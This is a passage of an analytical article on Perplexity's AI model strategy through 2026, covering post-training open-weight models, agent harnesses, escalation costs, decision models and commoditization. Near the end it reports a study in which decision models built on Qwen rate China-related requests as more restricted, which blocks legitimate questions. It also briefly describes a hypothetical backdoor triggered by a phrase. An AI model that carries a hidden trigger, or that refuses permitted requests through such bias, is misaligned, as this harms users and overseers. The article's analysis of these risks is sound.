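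Pachocki also disagrees with how Srinivas divides the work. He writes that most other techniques make use of an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset. Srinivas had said something similar in 2024, when he told Fridman that post-training has little effect without a capable base model. If both are right, Perplexity's bet on post-training depends on other companies continuing to pre-train models. The risk is that closed laboratories will improve their base models faster than the makers of open-weight models can, which would leave Perplexity's post-training starting further behind each year.

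### One model to search and to write

By April 2026 Perplexity was post-training Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Srinivas announced the post-trained model on X and said it would soon be used for most of the product's everyday work. Over two and a half years Perplexity had built on models from Mistral, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which is good evidence that it could change base models when a better one appeared.

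In the earlier system, a router decided which tools to call, such as web search, and another model summarised the results. Perplexity had been trying to make the router cheaper since 2023. Srinivas said the Qwen-based model was the company's first post-trained model to be good at search and tool calls at the same time, so it could do both jobs.

If someone asks whether the Warriors have played better since their star was injured, the model has to find the date of the injury and the results before and after it, and perhaps run a calculation. With separate models, the router might collect the season's results but not the date, leaving the summariser without it. A single model can search again if the date is missing from what it has read, and it can use the whole search history when it writes the answer. But a single model is difficult to train, because training it on one job can make it worse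 at the other.

Srinivas said the model "achieves Pareto optimality on accuracy-cost curves". This means that any model in the comparison that beat it on accuracy or cost did worse on the other. In an invented example, model A gets 90% of questions right at one cent each, B gets 93% at four cents, and C gets 88% at two cents. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, but C is not, because A is more accurate and cheaper. A company that chooses A can truthfully say its model is Pareto-optimal even though B is more accurate.

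Srinivas wrote that the new model was more cost-efficient than the closed models GPT and Sonnet at answering the questions Perplexity receives each day. A more cost-efficient model can still be less accurate. He named no versions of GPT or Sonnet and gave no figures for accuracy or price, so an outsider can't tell how much quality Perplexity gave up, if any. The claim also covers only those everyday questions, which the company designed the model to answer, and many of them can be answered from a recent web page.

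The Qwen-based model was already handling "a significant chunk" of daily traffic on Perplexity's own inference platform (the system that runs its models), and Srinivas intended it to serve all default traffic "pretty soon", presumably meaning questions from people who haven't picked a model. In 2023 he said a company should never serve a bad model to save money, because users would leave. If he still believed that, he must have thought this model was good enough for nearly everyone. But Perplexity loses money on every query from the many default users who pay nothing, so he also had a strong reason to accept slightly worse answers at a much lower cost.

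In 2024 he had told Fridman that he didn't care whether Sonar became the default, although Perplexity would work towards it. Now he announced a plan to make one of the company's own models the default, citing cost. This fits his original case for training models better than the case for neutrality between them. Moving the default would also leave OpenAI and Anthropic mainly with hard questions and subscribers who specifically chose their models.

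With the change, Perplexity would depend more on Alibaba, as it had on Meta, but only for future models. If Alibaba stopped releasing open weights, Perplexity would have to find another base model or its own models would fall behind. Srinivas did not say whether Qwen had needed the same treatment as R1 for politically sensitive subjects. This would matter more for a default model, because most of its users would not have chosen it.

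Srinivas promised more research on models that Perplexity was training for its browser, Comet, and for Computer, a product that carries out longer tasks.

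## Since June 2026: agents, escalation and the price of models

In June 2026 Srinivas told 20VC that "The model is no longer the product." His examples were Perplexity Computer, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each pairs a model with a harness, software that gives the model tools, runs it in a loop and manages its context. Perplexity had been making this case since it launched Computer in February, when Fortune (2026) interviewed Srinivas and printed the line "The orchestration is the product. The model is a tool." Orchestration here means choosing the model and tool for each step of a task.

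20VC's episode page lists "Why Search Is Not the Future of AI" among the topics. According to the page, Perplexity had tripled its revenue since January, to well over $500 million a year.

A model on its own only produces text. Suppose a subscriber asks Computer to work out whether the Warriors have played better without their star, put the results in a spreadsheet and email it to a colleague. The harness sends the model this request with a list of available tools. The model writes an instruction to use one of them, such as a web search. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model chooses the next step. This may go on for dozens of rounds. When the context fills up, the harness has to shorten or drop older material while keeping details the task still needs, such as the date the star was injured.

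Srinivas's earlier case for neutrality was that Perplexity could use whichever model wrote the best answer to each question. With a harness, it can also switch models during a task. A cheap model can read the match reports and a better one can do the analysis, while the files, tools and instructions stay in place.

Differences between models also matter more in long tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of such tasks, while one that is right 98% of the time will finish about 36%. Few people would notice that difference in a single search answer. A good harness reduces these failures by checking the work and letting the model try again, so the example supports Srinivas's interest in harnesses more than it supports treating models as interchangeable.

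Perplexity has published one test that bears on how much a harness adds. TechSpot reports that Computer, running the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 82.6% on an internal benchmark of 53 office and research tasks that Perplexity designed. Two rival harnesses, Pi and Hermes, scored 77.6% and 74.0%. If all three ran the same model, Perplexity's harness accounts for its five-point lead over Pi, a difference of fewer than three tasks.

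There is better evidence that a harness and a model can come from different companies. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, inside Claude Code. It reports very easy set-up and only minor problems, and calls GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model that feels right as a general agent in such software. But in two of Srinivas's three examples, OpenAI and Anthropic make both the harness and the model, and can tailor each to the other. His examples show that the harness matters, but not that a company without a frontier model will build the best harness.

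### The GLM-based model and escalation

In July 2026 Perplexity released a research preview of a model it had post-trained from GLM-5.2. The model does most tasks itself and escalates to a frontier model when a task is too hard. By the company's figures, this setup cost roughly a third as much as using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

GLM-5.2 was a sensible base for this. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), Z.ai had trained it specifically on long-running tasks and given it a million-token context window, five times the size of GLM-5's. Z.ai also released the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

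The saving from escalation depends on two numbers. Let the cost of doing a task on the frontier model be 1, let the open model cost *c*, and let a share *e* of tasks also go to the frontier model at full price. Then

average cost = c + e

In an invented example, the open model costs 0.2 and 15% of tasks go on to the frontier model, so the average is 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. The saving shrinks by one percentage point for every extra point of escalation:

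| Share of tasks escalated | Average cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 80% |
| 15% | 0.35 | 65% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 30% |
| 80% | 1.00 | none |

Above 80%, it would be cheaper to send everything straight to the frontier model.

Even when only 15% of tasks escalate, the frontier laboratory receives 0.15 of every 0.35 spent, or 43% of the money. Halving the open model's price would lower the average only to 0.25, while doubling the frontier laboratory's price would raise it to 0.50. Escalation therefore reduces Perplexity's exposure to its suppliers, the serious part of the wrapper objection, by less than the share of tasks suggests.

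A cost of one third could come from an open model that costs 0.20 and escalates 13% of Perplexity's tasks to an outside model, or from one that costs 0.05 and escalates 28%.

The model also has to detect when it is failing. Suppose 20 tasks in 100 are too hard for it and it escalates only 15 of them. The average cost is still 0.35, but five customers get bad work. If Perplexity set the model to escalate 30 tasks, including all 20 hard ones, the cost would rise to 0.50. A cost figure is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy figure for the same setting.

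Real systems don't follow the formula exactly. A model can hand over one difficult step instead of the whole task, which costs less, but the frontier model still has to read enough of the history to understand that step. In a coding benchmark from Perplexity's work on local models, a model on the user's own machine called Claude Opus 5 only for the harder parts. This arrangement cost an estimated $0.415 per task, 36% less than the $0.65 for using Opus 5 throughout. Running a model on a machine the user already owns adds little to the bill, so most of the $0.415 presumably went to Anthropic.

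### Decision models, and what became of Sonar

Deciding whether to escalate is a yes-or-no question that does not require a large model. In autumn 2026 Perplexity began selling pplx-decider, a series of small models that classify, route or score inputs without writing prose. EconoTimes' *Perplexity Sets Input Fees for Two Decision Models at $0.01 and $0.02* (2026) gives the October prices, which are per million input tokens, with no charge for output. The cheaper model has 4 billion parameters.

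One use is reranking, in which a model puts a shortlist of search results into a better order. hev mind's *Reranking Just Got Cheaper* (2026) tested this on three public collections using nDCG@10, a score that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. If only one document is relevant, ranking it first scores 1 and ranking it third scores 0.5. Perplexity's v1.2 model averaged 0.511, and the best specialist model, made by Mixedbread, differed by only 0.0001, which is far too little to be meaningful.

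In September the Mixedbread model cost $1.42 per 1,000 queries. In October Perplexity's model matched it for $0.20, and Mixedbread had cut its own price to about $0.27. This is outside evidence that Perplexity can post-train a small model as good as a specialist's. It is also a clear case of commoditization, with Perplexity as a seller. If the two models are interchangeable, neither company can charge much for its own.

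Perplexity kept working on the series. In November, the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网, 2026) reported that version 1.3 reached 91.6% accuracy on 63 classification tasks and cost 61% less than a rival called Jev.

The Sonar name has become less prominent. SparkPulse, which summarises software companies' release notes, records that Perplexity removed the sonar-reasoning model around the end of 2025. A couple of months later, Perplexity opened its Agent API to all developers, and soon added models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia. In August 2026, documentation from TanStack, a maker of open-source programming tools, still showed developers how to call sonar and sonar-pro. One reseller stopped listing Sonar on 26 October. Resellers drop models for their own reasons, so this does not establish that Perplexity closed the service, and Sonar's status since then is unclear. Perplexity's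 newer models use the pplx name again, as its models did in 2023.

### Two forecasts and Sun Microsystems

In July 2026 Srinivas forecast a better than even chance of Fable 5 quality at a third to a quarter of the price within six months, and an Opus 4.8-grade model on a local device within twelve. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use that June. The deadlines are January and July 2027, and neither forecast has yet failed or come true.

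He also drew a comparison with Sun Microsystems, which grew rich in the 1990s by selling expensive servers built around its own chips and operating system. Cheaper machines running the free Linux system then became good enough for most buyers, and Oracle bought Sun in 2010. He was presumably likening the closed laboratories to Sun and open-weight models to Linux.

The comparison works well for jobs that stay the same. A company that needed to serve web pages in 2003 had little reason to pay extra for Sun's hardware once a cheap machine could do it. But buyers of frontier models keep giving them harder jobs, and an open model that matches Fable 5 in January will be matching the best public model of the previous June. Sun's decline also didn't make everything in computing cheap, since Intel earned a great deal from the chips in the machines that replaced Sun's. Srinivas may expect something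 similar. 20VC lists his predictions that Micron, which makes memory chips, could become more valuable than Meta and that electrical power will be the biggest bottleneck.

The forecast about local devices is harder to meet than the one about price. A provider can cut the price of a very large model by running it efficiently for thousands of customers, but a local model has to fit in one machine's memory. At four bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 13.5 gigabytes for its parameters, while a 550-billion-parameter model needs 275 gigabytes, more than the 128 gigabytes in Nvidia's DGX Spark desktop computer.

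Perplexity moved in this direction in August with Portable Computer, a version of Computer that runs on the user's own machine. Internet Info Agency's *Perplexity AI Launches Localized Agent Digital Employee* (2026) says that it ran either Qwen3.8-27B or PPLX-27B, Perplexity's own fine-tuned model, and would first support the DGX Spark. It could also use cloud models when necessary. The score of 82.6% on Perplexity's benchmark suggests that such a machine can already do a good deal of office work. It does not show that the model is as good as Opus 4.8, because that would require testing both models on the same tasks in the same harness.

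### Are models becoming commodities?

The price of running an open model behaves much as Srinivas predicted. ModelIndex.ai's *Nemotron 3 Ultra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed eight providers for that model, which Nvidia released with open weights in June. On 25 November the cheapest charged $0.25 per million input tokens and $2.00 per million output tokens, while CoreWeave charged $0.50 and $2.15. Buyers can switch providers fairly easily, but speeds differed. The cheapest provider generated 268 tokens a second, and one of DeepInfra's services generated 32.

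When Z.ai launched GLM-5.2, it cost $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A task with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would have cost $1.84 at those prices, ignoring discounts for repeated text, and would cost $0.45 with the cheapest Nemotron provider. The difference indicates how little a company now needs to spend on work that either model can do, but it is not a fall in the price of a fixed level of quality, because the two models are not equally capable.

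Quality is harder to compare. GLM-5.2 launched in third place among all available models, open or closed, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote its own software-engineering benchmark so that no model could have been trained on the problems. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on it than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the model in Srinivas's forecast. Whether his forecasts come true may depend on which kind of test people use.

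Open models have since improved. By 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, as Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open models were still some months behind the closed ones.

Perplexity's own purchases are evidence against full commoditization. In September, OpenAI's *Perplexity trusts GPT-6 Astra with end-to-end systems* described how Perplexity used the model to change software and monitor live systems. Johnny Ho, a Perplexity co-founder, has it build small test programs that imitate the responses of other services, so it can check an application from start to finish. He said Perplexity could trust it with whole systems and "check in on it much less frequently" than with earlier models.

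This is a customer story on the seller's website, so the praise is expected, and the purchase is better evidence. Perplexity has its own post-trained models, knows how to run open ones cheaply and has good reason to prefer them, yet it used a frontier model for work where a mistake could break its product. Ho also said that Perplexity's search engine improves whenever the model gets better at writing code, because the model can then write better search programs. If so, a better frontier model improves even the part of the product that Srinivas considers Perplexity's own. The company's deal with Microsoft fits the same pattern.

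Model neutrality allows for all this, but commoditization is a stronger claim, and the need to escalate is evidence against it. If models were interchangeable, there would be no reason to send the hardest 15% of tasks to one that costs several times as much. The evidence suggests that models become commodities some months after release, and that the newest ones keep their price as long as there are tasks only they can do.

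Whether post-training is a good investment depends on how long its advantage lasts. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, has said that the next base model used to overtake post-trained models. A company could spend months teaching a model to review contracts, only for a new general model to do it better without special training. Harvey's remark implies that this has changed. Strong open models now arrive often enough for a company to keep its examples and tests and repeat the training on each new base, as Perplexity has done. But the closed labs' base models also improved quickly in 2026, and a specialist model that can escalate to them is less vulnerable to being overtaken than one working alone.

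### The objection to Chinese base models

Several of the models behind Perplexity's savings come from China, which has become a political problem in Washington. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the report found that start-ups and large firms were adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

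Srinivas's answer to this kind of objection is that Perplexity hosts the models in the United States and that it planned a version of its escalating model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

When Perplexity runs a Chinese model on American servers, a customer's documents do not go to Z.ai or Alibaba. But hosting does not change what the model learned in training, as Perplexity had found when R1 gave evasive answers about China.

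The problem seems to have returned in the small decision models. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) compared 496 matched pairs of requests, one about China and the other about somewhere else. On average, pplx-decider-v1.2 rated the requests about China 16 points higher on a 100-point scale of how strongly a request should be restricted. The gap was 5.1 points for Google's decision model and almost zero for OpenAI's. Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen, the base model, rather than to Perplexity's training data.

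Leybovich's company, Hirundo, sells a patch for this bias, so it benefits from finding that the bias is large. Matched pairs are still a reasonable way to look for it, and Cloudflare's model, also built on Qwen, had nearly the same gap. The effect could be hard for a user to notice. If a developer uses a decision model to screen requests, an analyst's question about Taiwanese chip factories might never reach the model that would have answered, and the analyst would see only a refusal. Hirundo reports that its patch reduced the bias by 46% to 82% across 17 models with almost no loss of accuracy, which suggests Perplexity could fix most of it.

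A hidden instruction would be more dangerous than a bias. In principle, somebody could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then do harm, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. The risk is greater for an agent with access to email and files than for a model that only writes search answers. Hosting the model in the United States does not reduce this risk, but a harness can limit it by restricting what the agent may do without permission.

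Changing the base model would answer more of the objection, including the proposed ban on federal contract work. Perplexity is better placed than most to do this because it has already moved between French, American and Chinese base models. Nemotron 3 Ultra was available from June 2026 and was cheap to run by November, but by early December there was no clear sign that Perplexity had released its version. In August the company was fine-tuning a much smaller Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for Portable Computer. That model has 30 billion parameters and uses only 3 billion for each token, so it is fast enough for a desktop machine but can't replace GLM-5.2 on the hardest tasks.
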